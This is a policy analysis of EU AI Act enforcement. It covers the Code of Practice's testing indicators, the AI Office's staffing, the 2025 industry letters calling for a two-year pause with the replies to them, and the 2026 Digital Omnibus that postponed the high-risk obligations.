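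Google made a related complaint that the draft's performance indicators would "set perverse incentives". It gave no example, but one indicator could have rewarded companies for identifying fewer risks. The indicator was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had compared the model's danger with and without safeguards, with a target of 100%. A company that identified ten risks and made the comparison for nine would score 90%, while a less careful company that identified only four and made the comparison for all of them would score 100%.

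An unreliable test can also give false assurance. If ten of 100 models are dangerous, a mediocre test might catch six of them and wrongly flag nine of the 90 safe ones. Of the 85 models that pass, four would be dangerous. A model that passes would therefore have a just under 5% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test, so even a mediocre test is worth having. But if the company, its customers and the regulator all treat a pass as proof of safety and drop their other precautions, the public could be worse off than with no test.

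This is a serious objection to crude indicators and to any code that treats a passing score as sufficient. It supports rules that leave the choice of method open, require companies to report the weaknesses of their tests, and change as the science does. The drafts already had some of these features. The objection gives less support to a delay, because companies publish test results anyway and can create false assurance even if the law doesn't require testing. A harmonised standard might make the problem worse than the Code does, because authorities presume that a company following one complies with the law.

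External evaluation is a partial remedy too. An outsider can notice that a test is too easy or that a company has stopped testing too soon, and has less reason than the company to keep quiet. This works only if the outsider is competent and gets enough access, and Microsoft pointed out that assessors are in short supply. But they are scarce partly because few companies have had to hire any. Requiring external evaluation, with an exemption for genuine shortages, gives people a reason to become assessors, whereas making it optional leaves demand up to the companies being assessed.

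### Whether the AI Office can judge the results

The AI Office needs staff who can read model evaluations and know when to doubt them. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (The Next Web, 28 July 2026) that the unit about to receive the new powers had 36 people. Before enforcement began, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, "including over 40 in its AI safety unit", most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The difference between 36 and "over 40" may come from different dates or ways of counting. By either count, the unit is small to supervise the most advanced models of several of the world's richest companies.

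After news about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, the member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. At that time the EU depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, and Virkkunen noted that from August 2026 companies would have to grant requests for access.

The AI Office had been slow to hire. When it had just over 125 staff, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had recruited some well-regarded researchers but still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says the adviser's post has since gone to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose work will include model testing and evaluation. The Office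 can also draw on the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, though the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it would conduct its proceedings, including its own model evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026) warned that the kind of access evaluators get significantly affects how rigorous their work can be and how far others can trust it. For instance, an evaluator who can only type questions into a model may not be able to tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has learned to refuse.

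*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the US law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the AI Office intends to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to its formal powers if these don't settle its concerns. This is sensible for a small team working with uncertain tests. Specialists can discuss why a test might have missed something, but a fine has to hold up in court, where a company could argue with some justification that the regulator's evidence is immature.

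One could argue from this that enforcement should wait until the Office is stronger. This argument concerns the regulator's readiness rather than the companies'. It has some force against heavy fines based on a single disputed evaluation, but much less against the companies' duty to evaluate, because they can test their models regardless of the Office's staffing. The year's gap before enforcement had also already given the Office this kind of delay.

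The case for investment is stronger. The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit in 2026. More staff could check whether a company's tests were as good as the best available, as the Act requires, though they would not settle what counts as cheating in a hacking test. Until the Office has those staff, it will rely heavily on what companies report about themselves, which is a further reason to have independent evaluators check those reports. The companies that opposed mandatory external evaluation did not explain how a regulator of this size could manage without such evaluators.

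## The open letters of summer 2025 calling for a two-year pause

Public calls to delay the AI Act peaked in June and early July 2025, when the Code of Practice was overdue and the duties for new general-purpose models were only weeks away.

### How the calls built up in June

Governments were among the first to ask for a delay. IAPP reported that Poland, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, suggested a possible pause at a meeting of ministers on 5 June, and that the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. Later that month, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025).

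Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reports that Kristersson told the Swedish parliament it was confusing for the Act to take effect "without there being common standards". This objection about missing standards fits the high-risk rules better than those for general-purpose models. In July he sent Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a list of requests that included a grace period for the Act, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

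On 26 June, as EU leaders met in Brussels, CCIA Europe, whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, asked them to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". It set no end date for the delay. It complained that the rules for general-purpose models still lacked essential guidance five weeks before they applied. It also warned that a rushed start could jeopardise a €3.4 trillion boost from AI to the EU economy by 2030, a figure it attributed to the Commission. The figure covers everything AI might add, and CCIA Europe did not estimate how much of it the missing guidance put at risk.

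Little in the argument was specific to AI. At about the same time, DIGITALEUROPE was asking for a one-year delay to the EU's Data Act, a law on data sharing, and also complained of unclear rules, IAPP reported.

On 30 June, start-up founders and investors published their own letter. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish healthcare company Kry, told Sifted that Kristersson had inspired him to write it (*Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout*, 2025). Its 33 signatories included a co-founder of the coding company Lovable and the chief operating officer of Synthesia, which makes AI video. They wanted a pause until the law was clear (MLex, *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act*, 2025). They called the Code "incomplete" and said companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form.

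Signatories and their colleagues talked more about cost in interviews with Sifted. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company, expected big companies to manage because they could afford lawyers and compliance staff, but thought start-ups might leave Europe. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia feared that without a common baseline, each member state would interpret and enforce the rules differently. That worry is reasonable for high-risk systems, which national authorities oversee, but it does not apply to the duties on general-purpose models, which the AI Office enforces for the whole EU.

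### Who signed the letter of 3 July

The best-known appeal came three days later from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. Its "Stop the Clock" letter asked the Commission to propose a two-year delay to the obligations for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, TotalEnergies and Mistral AI.

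Press reports gave different numbers of signatories. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counted 46, while Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported 50. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* also has 50 names, four of which are associations or the initiative itself. By July 2026, the list published by the EU AI Champions Initiative had grown to 58, with additions such as the image company Freepik and the Dutch Startup Association.

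Neither Alphabet nor Meta is on either list, although Tech Defused named both as signatories. Tech Defused probably confused this letter with CCIA Europe's appeal a week earlier. Siemens Energy signed the letter, although Euronews (2025) named Siemens, a separate company.

Few of the signatories make general-purpose models. Mistral does, and Black Forest Labs and ElevenLabs, which develop image and speech models, had reason to check whether theirs met the Act's definition. Most of the others, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour, Lufthansa and the sugar producer Südzucker, buy AI or build products with it, so the obligations they asked to delay would mostly fall on their suppliers.

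### What the letter argued

The letter is short, and nearly every claim in it that supports a delay is about missing guidance or about cost and competitiveness.

| Claim in the letter | Reason it belongs to |
|---|---|
| EU rules are "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" | Missing guidance, so far as the rules are unclear; cost, so far as they overlap and are complex |
| The rules endanger European champions and keep industry from using AI at the scale that global competition requires | Cost and competitiveness |
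| Guidelines and standards are still in preparation | Missing guidance |
| The Code of Practice "has yet to be released" | Missing guidance |
| Companies need time for "reasonable implementation" | Missing guidance |
| A pause would leave time to simplify the rules | Cost and competitiveness |
| A pause would show investors that Europe is serious about competitiveness | Cost and competitiveness |

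The letter comes closest to a view on risk when it asks for "more proportionate" regulation, which might imply that the dangers are too small to justify the burden. But it also counts "regulatory guardrails" among Europe's advantages and accepts that AI must be regulated, provided the rules are simple and practical. It does not argue that the Code goes beyond the Act or that systemic risks are unproven, and it doesn't mention model evaluation.

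The letter's omission of the immaturity argument is weak evidence of what the signatories believed. The head of a supermarket chain has little reason to hold a view on how to test a model for hacking skills, and a letter that both Airbus and a toy maker must agree to sign will tend to include only complaints they share. The letter does show that dozens of companies could publicly argue for a two-year delay without using the immaturity argument.

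The lack of guidance alone could not justify a two-year delay for general-purpose models. The original plan gave providers three months with the Code before the duties began, so moving the start from 2 August to 10 October 2025 would have restored the time they lost. Later that year, CCIA Europe requested 12 months from the Code's publication, which would have ended in July 2026, more than a year before the August 2027 date implied by the letter's request. The argument for the rest of the delay depended on the pause's other purpose, simplifying the rules before they took effect.

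The case was stronger for high-risk systems. If the full set of standards arrived in December 2026, as DIGITALEUROPE had warned, and companies then needed a year to implement them, those duties would have begun in December 2027. That delay accounts for 16 of the 24 months the letter requested. The *Joint Letter* from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, asked the Commission to delay enforcement of the high-risk rules only, because the standards would not be finished in time.

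The request also left little time to legislate. The letter appeared 30 days before the duties for general-purpose models began and asked for the pause to start before "key obligations enter into force". The Commission would have had to draft a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council to adopt it, within those 30 days. The Digital Omnibus on AI later took about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

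### How much time providers had

The letter was right that the Code had not been published by 3 July. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) reports that participants in the drafting saw an overview of the final text that day. The Code was published on 10 July, 69 days late.

| Time between the Code's publication and | If the Code had appeared on 2 May | As it happened |
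|---|---|---|
| the start of duties for new models, 2 August 2025 | 92 days | 23 days |
| the Commission's power to fine, 2 August 2026 | 457 days | 388 days |
| the deadline for older models, 2 August 2027 | 822 days | 753 days |

Because the Code was published late, providers lost three-quarters of their preparation time before the duties began, but only 15% of the time before anyone could fine them. Companies determined to comply from the first day had a real grievance, but those that mainly feared a penalty still had nearly 13 months to prepare.

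Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk argued that providers had known what to prepare for since mid-2024, when the Act's text, including the obligations, became public. Neither was neutral, since Caroli had worked on the Act for Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which had taken part in drafting the Code.

Their argument is convincing for the duties that apply to every provider. A developer didn't need the Code to record how it trained a model or to write a copyright policy. The Code supplied a standard form for the documentation, and a company that already kept good records could fill it in fairly quickly. A company that had not recorded where its training data came from had more work to do. A delay would have helped it with models it had already trained, but would also have let companies train new ones for two more years without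 keeping the records.

Providers of models with systemic risk had more to do. Ten of the Code's 12 commitments belong to the safety and security chapter, which applies to only 5 to 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Many of these companies had already published safety frameworks under voluntary commitments made at a summit in Seoul. Caroli and Uuk also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledged in February that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices. These companies had therefore already done some of the preparation, although the Code was still a draft in February and a published framework may promise less than the Code requires.

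Caroli and Uuk went too far when they wrote that the compliance tools were ready. Their article appeared a few hours before the Code did, when participants had seen only the overview. Partnership on AI noted that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did not confirm that the Code met the Act's requirements until the week the duties began. Before then, a company preparing to sign could not be certain that the Commission would accept the Code as a way to show compliance.

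### Companies that use or adapt models

A retailer that runs a website chatbot on a model rented from Mistral has no obligations under Articles 53 and 55. It didn't need the Code, and its own position under those articles was the same whether they took effect in 23 days or two years.

A company that builds on someone else's model could lose from a delay, because Article 53 entitles it to information about that model. For example, a small firm that makes a high-risk tool for ranking job applicants needs to know the underlying model's limitations to assess its tool. Under the original timetable, the model's developer had to provide that information a year before the firm's own duties began. The letter's request to move both dates by two years would have kept the one-year gap, but in the meantime the firm would have depended on whatever the developer chose to disclose.

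Companies that adapt models had a better reason to complain. A firm that trains an existing model further on its own legal or medical documents has to know whether this makes it a provider, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), rather than the Code, answers that question and was meant to help companies understand what the law expects of them. According to Euronews, the Commission had planned to publish both documents in May or June. The guidelines came out even later than the Code, so a firm unsure of its status had less time with them than the 23 days that providers had with the Code. Still, firms in this position needed guidelines and perhaps a few months to absorb them rather than a two-year pause.

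### Mistral's two positions

On 3 July, Mistral signed the letter asking for a two-year pause. By 1 August, it had also signed the Code, which set out in detail what the law required immediately.

Mistral could consistently ask for the law to be changed and sign the Code as a way to comply with the law as it stood. Once the Commission had refused a delay, Mistral had to comply whether or not it signed, and signatories would be treated more leniently in the first year. The letter had also criticized the Code's absence, but the Code was available by August.

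Mistral's signature on the code of practice weakens the claim that providers needed two years. If the company had thought the measures unworkable, it could have refused to sign, as Meta did. Its signature shows that a European developer with far fewer resources than Google was willing to commit soon after seeing the final text. It doesn't prove that compliance was easy, since Mistral may have signed partly because fines were a year away, or because customers and officials would have noticed if it hadn't.

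Mistral had changed its view of regulation before. Caroli and Uuk point out that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said publicly three months before the letter that regulation was not Europe's problem. They treat the letter as a reversal, which it appears to be.

Mistral's complaint went beyond the missing Code, because the company kept pressing for lighter regulation after the Code was out. In 2026 Mensch and the heads of SAP, Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens met von der Leyen to discuss the EU's technology laws, The Stack reported. In an accompanying article they complained that Europe was still debating regulation while others had moved on to using AI in robots and other physical systems. Airbus and ASML had also signed the 2025 letter, so at least three of its signatories still wanted simpler rules after the missing guidance had been published.

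### The Commission's refusal

The Commission answered on 4 July, the day after the letter. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no stop the clock." He also ruled out a grace period and a pause. His reason was purely legal, according to the transcript in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). The Parliament and the Council had written the dates into the Act, and the Commission had to enforce them.

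This was true but did not fully answer the letter, which asked the Commission to propose changing the law, not to ignore it. Regnier did not say that a delay would be harmful or that companies had had enough time.

Regnier also said that signatories could discuss with the Commission when they would begin to apply the Code, and he mentioned the end of the year. He promised a service desk to help companies comply. Another Commission spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for the digital simplification package due later in 2025, according to IAPP.

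Part of the uncertainty came from Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. A journalist at the briefing cited an interview in which she had said that the standards would be ready the following month, that the Commission would then decide whether to stop the clock, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. He added that the standards were not expected until summer 2026. Regnier replied that they would be ready "when they will be ready" and noted that they mattered mainly for the high-risk rules. If the standards arrived in summer 2026 and companies then had a year to comply, the high-risk duties could not begin that August.

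The refusal therefore held more firmly for general-purpose models, whose duties did begin on time, than for high-risk systems.

### Replies from researchers and campaigners

The researchers' main letter came on 25 June, before most of the industry appeals, and defended the Code's content more than the Act's timetable. More than 40 people and organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, signed the letter, which urged von der Leyen to resist pressure to weaken the Code. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn* quotes their warning that the largest providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing".

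Their letter had three demands, as CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* summarises them:

- Independent outsiders should have to test models that may pose systemic risk, so that commercial pressure to release a model doesn't decide whether it is safe enough.
- The Code should have a procedure for regular updates and another for emergency amendments if a large-scale threat is imminent.
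- The AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people, and the whole Office to 200.

This letter focused on risk and testing, which the chief executives had left out. Its signatories also expected methods and threats to keep changing, but concluded that the Code should be easy to amend. An emergency procedure makes sense on that premise, because a danger could develop in two months while a rule took two years to revise. The demand for staff went largely unmet. A year later the enforcement team had only 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

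The researchers also said that a weaker Code would shift the burden of compliance to start-ups and smaller firms. If a developer doesn't test its model for a flaw, every company that builds on the model has to test for it or accept the risk. Elf had argued that the Act would favour large companies because they could afford to comply. Both can be right, because Elf was referring to start-ups that have their own duties under the Act, while the researchers were referring to start-ups that depend on a large supplier.

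Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, signed the researchers' letter and rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation. In ALLAI's *Open Letter* she said that a true innovator designs a car with brakes. But several of her examples, including social scoring and manipulation by AI, were practices the Act had banned since February 2025. The chief executives asked in their letter to postpone obligations that had not yet begun, so those bans would have stayed in force.

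EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) answered the calls for delay more directly on 9 July. Its signatories were 43 organisations and nine individual experts, including Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the legal scholar Karen Yeung. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change to the Act. Companies had sometimes made a similar demand for evidence before the EU imposed new duties.

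Opponents of the pause also feared that a delay would lead to weaker rules. Earlier in 2025 the Commission had proposed simplifying its corporate sustainability laws, and in the opponents' view the proposal significantly weakened the laws. The chief executives' letter gave them some reason to worry, since it presented the pause as an opportunity for "further simplification".

The campaigners' argument about the late standards was weaker. They wrote that industry was mainly responsible for the delay and so should not use it as an argument. This may be partly true, since company employees do much of the work on standards committees. However, DIGITALEUROPE had given other causes, and even if large companies did slow the work down, a start-up without a seat on any committee would still have no standard to follow.

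Both sides claimed to be defending legal certainty. Companies said they could not plan without guidance. Caroli and Uuk replied that moving the dates would create new uncertainty and penalise firms that had prepared in good faith. The Code's publication on 10 July strengthened their argument about general-purpose models, because companies now had both the Code to follow and a date, and reopening the Act would have put that date in doubt. For high-risk systems, companies had a date, but most of the standards were still missing.

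Members of the European Parliament were divided over a delay. CCIA Europe said in June that some had called for a pause. The members who had negotiated the Act objected mainly to the Code's content, both in their March letter and in another after the final text appeared. IAPP reported that in the later letter, Benifei, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara and two colleagues alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker measures on risk. Benifei still wanted companies to follow the Code, and said that the concessions they had won left them "no excuse" not to. McNamara had said that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum it needed to work.

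## The Digital Omnibus: which obligations were delayed

In July 2025 the European Commission's spokesman ruled out delaying the AI Act. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay, but only for the obligations on high-risk AI systems. Its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation delayed the high-risk obligations by between half and two-thirds of the time the chief executives had requested, and did not delay the obligations for general-purpose models.

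### The dates before and after

William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces the original wording of Article 113, which set the Act's timetable. The table compares those dates with the ones in the Commission's proposal and the final Regulation. The chief executives named no dates in their letter, so the column for their request shows the original dates plus two years.

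| Obligation | Original date | Two-year request | Commission's proposal | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | Not specified | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Not specified | No change | 2 August 2027 |
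| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | Six months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | Not requested | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
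| Marking AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Not requested | No change | 2 August 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for AI in products by 12 months. The new date for listed uses matches the one implied by DIGITALEUROPE's 2025 estimates.

Delaying the obligations for general-purpose models would have been more drastic, because lawmakers would have had to suspend duties that companies were already supposed to be meeting. The duties on new models had applied for three and a half months when the Commission published its proposal.

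The Regulation amends Articles 50 and 56 of the Act but not Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold and the duties on general-purpose models. It also leaves unchanged the articles on the Commission's powers over those models and on fines for their providers. In Article 111, it rewrites the paragraph on older high-risk systems but keeps the one that gives older general-purpose models until August 2027 to comply. The Regulation therefore does not include the higher threshold requested by CCIA Europe, the exemption for existing models requested by DIGITALEUROPE, or the repeal of Chapter V requested by Meta.

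### The leaked draft

Early reports had suggested a broader proposal. The press obtained a draft in the first week of November 2025, and The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big tech* (2025) described it as a pause to parts of the Act. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) relayed a similar account from the Financial Times. The Express Tribune's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025) reported that Brussels was considering a one-year grace period and softer enforcement. The Commission confirmed only that "a reflection" on possible delays was "still ongoing".

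According to *LEAKED* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, the draft Digital Omnibus would have given makers of generative AI products already on the market another year to add machine-readable watermarks to what the products generate. It would also have postponed penalties for missing watermarks until 2 August 2027. CMS lists no delay to the duties on general-purpose models or to the fines for breaching them.

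The published proposal did not include the later date for watermarking penalties. The Commission shortened the grace period to six months and mentioned no separate date for fines in its account of the timetable changes.

During the negotiations, Germany suggested giving governments more time to set up their national supervisors, or having the Commission wait before acting against governments that were late. In comments that member states submitted in early 2026, Ireland supported considering this. The deadline for supervisors is in Article 113(b), the same provision that started the model duties in August 2025. An amendment to it could have moved both dates, but the German suggestion concerned only the governments' lateness. The final law did not change Article 113(b). If anyone in the Parliament or the Council did propose to delay the model duties or the fines, the attempt failed.

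### Marking AI-generated content

The watermarking rule, Article 50(2) of the Act, requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. It applies to the finished system, such as a chatbot or an image generator, whereas Articles 53 and 55 apply to the model inside it.

One company often has both sets of duties. Suppose a developer released a model in September 2025 and a chatbot built on it a month later. It has had to meet the duties on the model since release, but it has until 2 December 2026 to mark the chatbot's output. If the developer launched an image generator in September 2026, it had to mark the images from the first day, because the grace period covers only systems on the market before 2 August 2026.

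This grace period shrank at every stage, from a year in the leaked draft to six months in the proposal and four months in the final law. Lawmakers explained in recital 38 that providers needed reasonable time to adapt "without disrupting the market". AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, notes that the extra time does not apply to the Act's other transparency duties. For example, a company must still tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system.

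### A start date that depended on standards

The Commission originally proposed that the duties for high-risk systems would begin only after it decided that companies had adequate support for complying, which could mean harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The duties for listed uses would begin six months after that decision, and those for AI in products after 12 months. If the Commission never made the decision, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

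If the Commission had declared the support adequate on 1 October 2026, a company selling software to rank job applicants would have had to comply by 1 April 2027, and a product manufacturer by 1 October 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to the software company, because the outer limit would have passed before the six months ended.

This was a version of what DIGITALEUROPE had asked for, but with an outer limit and a shorter wait for the listed uses. It also left companies unable to plan. Cooley's *Proposed ‘Digital Omnibus on AI’ Will Impact Businesses’ AI Compliance Roadmaps* (2025) objected that there was "no clear test for adequacy". The Commission might have accepted guidelines as adequate while companies were still waiting for the standards, and it would have been judging, in part, its own guidelines.

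Ireland told the other governments that fixed, predictable extensions were essential for legal certainty. The Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates. In recital 40, they told the Commission to have its support measures ready in time, both for legal certainty and to avoid further delays.

They fixed the dates at the latest the Commission had proposed. The mechanism could only have started the duties earlier, so companies received the longest delay the Commission had offered and the certainty that it would not end sooner.

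They also lost the link between the start date and the readiness of standards, so the duties will now begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin, to publish a promised template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. If the template were as late as the Code of Practice was, companies would have about three weeks to use it before the duties began.

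### From proposal to law

The new dates caused little dispute between the lawmakers. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that by the start of April 2026 the Parliament and the Council both supported postponing the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. They had to hurry because the duties for listed uses would begin on 2 August 2026 unless the new law was in force by then.

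The hardest negotiations were about products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, whose manufacturers already have to follow safety laws for their own sectors. The Parliament wanted to take all such products out of the Act's direct rules and have the Commission add AI requirements to the sectoral laws later. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) recounts that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz took up the industry's cause and lobbied other governments and the Commission. Most governments had been unsympathetic at first, and talks broke down a week before the final deal.

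Supporters of the change argued that two overlapping sets of rules cost manufacturers money without making anyone safer. Michael McNamara, the Parliament's lead negotiator, acknowledged to Soares that the overlaps could be difficult for companies, but warned that moving the rules into sectoral law could delay the standards further. Caroli described a doll whose chatbot tells a child to do something harmful. She said nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until lawmakers updated the toy safety rules.

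In the end, machinery was the only one of the 12 sectors to leave the Act's main framework. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Negotiators reached the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May, after nine hours of talks. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, replacing the amendments it had passed in March, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The law was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force three days later, six days before the first of the delayed obligations were due to apply.

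The final text adds one prohibition that the Commission had not proposed. After users of xAI's chatbot Grok made huge numbers of sexual deepfakes, lawmakers banned AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for this use if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the maker has not taken adequate precautions. It applies from 2 December 2026.

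The Digital Omnibus weakened one duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems had had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to support their staff's learning, which Caroli describes as less stringent. The Commission had wanted to go further and make governments and itself responsible for encouraging such training. *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, an unofficial online guide, concludes that the law rolled back nothing already in force, which is right about the dates but not about this duty. Apart from changes like these and the removal of machinery, the law mostly postponed obligations rather than diluting them, and Caroli found the core requirements "substantively unchanged".

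### The official reasons

The Parliament and the Council explained why they postponed the high-risk duties in the law's recitals, the numbered opening paragraphs that set out lawmakers' reasons. In recital 40 they wrote that standards, common specifications and guidance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies, and that keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs. In recital 2 they also blamed delays in the national arrangements for assessing whether systems comply.

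The Commission had used almost the same words in its proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service also cited the slow designation of national authorities and the late standards.

This was the readiness argument, which treated cost as a result of unreadiness. In recital 37, the lawmakers took the risks of high-risk systems as given, listing bias, "unpredictable model behaviour" and vulnerability to attack among the risks inherent in AI systems. They did not claim in these recitals that the risks of AI were unproven or that nobody could measure them.

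The recitals also did not explain why the standards were late. Unsettled science could have caused some of that delay, but it can't explain the missing national authorities, which governments had to designate by August 2025. Designating an authority requires money, staff and a decision about which ministry is in charge, but it doesn't require researchers to agree.

In some cases, the shortage of assessors was a better reason for delay than the missing standards. A company can demonstrate compliance without a harmonised standard, as DIGITALEUROPE had conceded. But certain high-risk systems need an assessment by an outside body designated under the Act. If no such body existed, a company that needed the assessment could not lawfully put its product on the market, however safe the product was.

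The Commission expected the package to save businesses and public administrations roughly €297 million to €433 million. Much of that would come from measures other than the delay, namely simpler paperwork for smaller companies and reduced registration requirements.

### Systems already on the market

The strongest objection to the delay was that some of its effects could be permanent. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The original Act contained this exemption, with a cut-off of August 2026 for the listed uses. Lawmakers postponed the cut-off along with the duties, which gave companies another 16 months to sell systems that might never have to comply.

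Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the provision was "a loophole". He thought it gave companies an incentive to release their riskiest systems early, because those have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory also expected some companies to rush their releases. Caroli gave the example of hiring software, saying that a tool on the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely".

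Under Recital 39, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so it also covers units sold later. If a company sells a single copy of its CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it can sell 5,000 more in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided that it leaves the design unchanged. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

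Few companies leave AI software unchanged for years, so many of these tools would probably lose their exemption eventually. How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. If ordinary retraining on new data counts, most products will lose the exemption quickly. If it doesn't, a supplier could keep updating its tool and remain exempt. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to avoid redesigns that would make their products fairer, since a redesign could trigger all the obligations.

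Supporters of the delay replied that the alternative was worse, because the requirements would otherwise have taken effect before the standards existed. Caroli reports that this was widely considered unworkable for industry. Her account therefore contains both the main justification for the law and an example of the problem that the law made worse.

The reply is a good argument for a later start, but not for permanently exempting systems sold in the meantime. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties and still required those systems to comply by some later date. The Act does this for older general-purpose models, and the Omnibus does so for the marking of AI-generated content. A permanent exemption is easier to defend for physical products such as medical equipment, which a manufacturer may not be able to alter once it is in a hospital, than for recruitment software that runs on the supplier's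 own servers.

The objection also casts doubt on how the Commission prepared the law. EDRi and its co-signatories had called in July 2025 for an impact assessment before any change to the Act. The Commission consulted widely, and its final call for evidence drew 513 responses, but it carried out no impact assessment. It said that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. In the same proposal, it predicted that the law would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights. A shorter delay, or the same delay with a deadline for existing systems, would have been obvious options to compare, and they would have had different effects on people ranked by hiring software.

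### What changed for companies that build models

The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged but altered some related rules. Among other changes, it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, a power that Nemitz and Oueslati had urged it to use in 2025. Lawmakers explained in recital 41 that codes have limited legal effect and that approving them in this way was not strictly necessary. Signatories can still use the Code to show compliance, but the Commission can no longer make it the standard for a company like Meta, which signed none of it.

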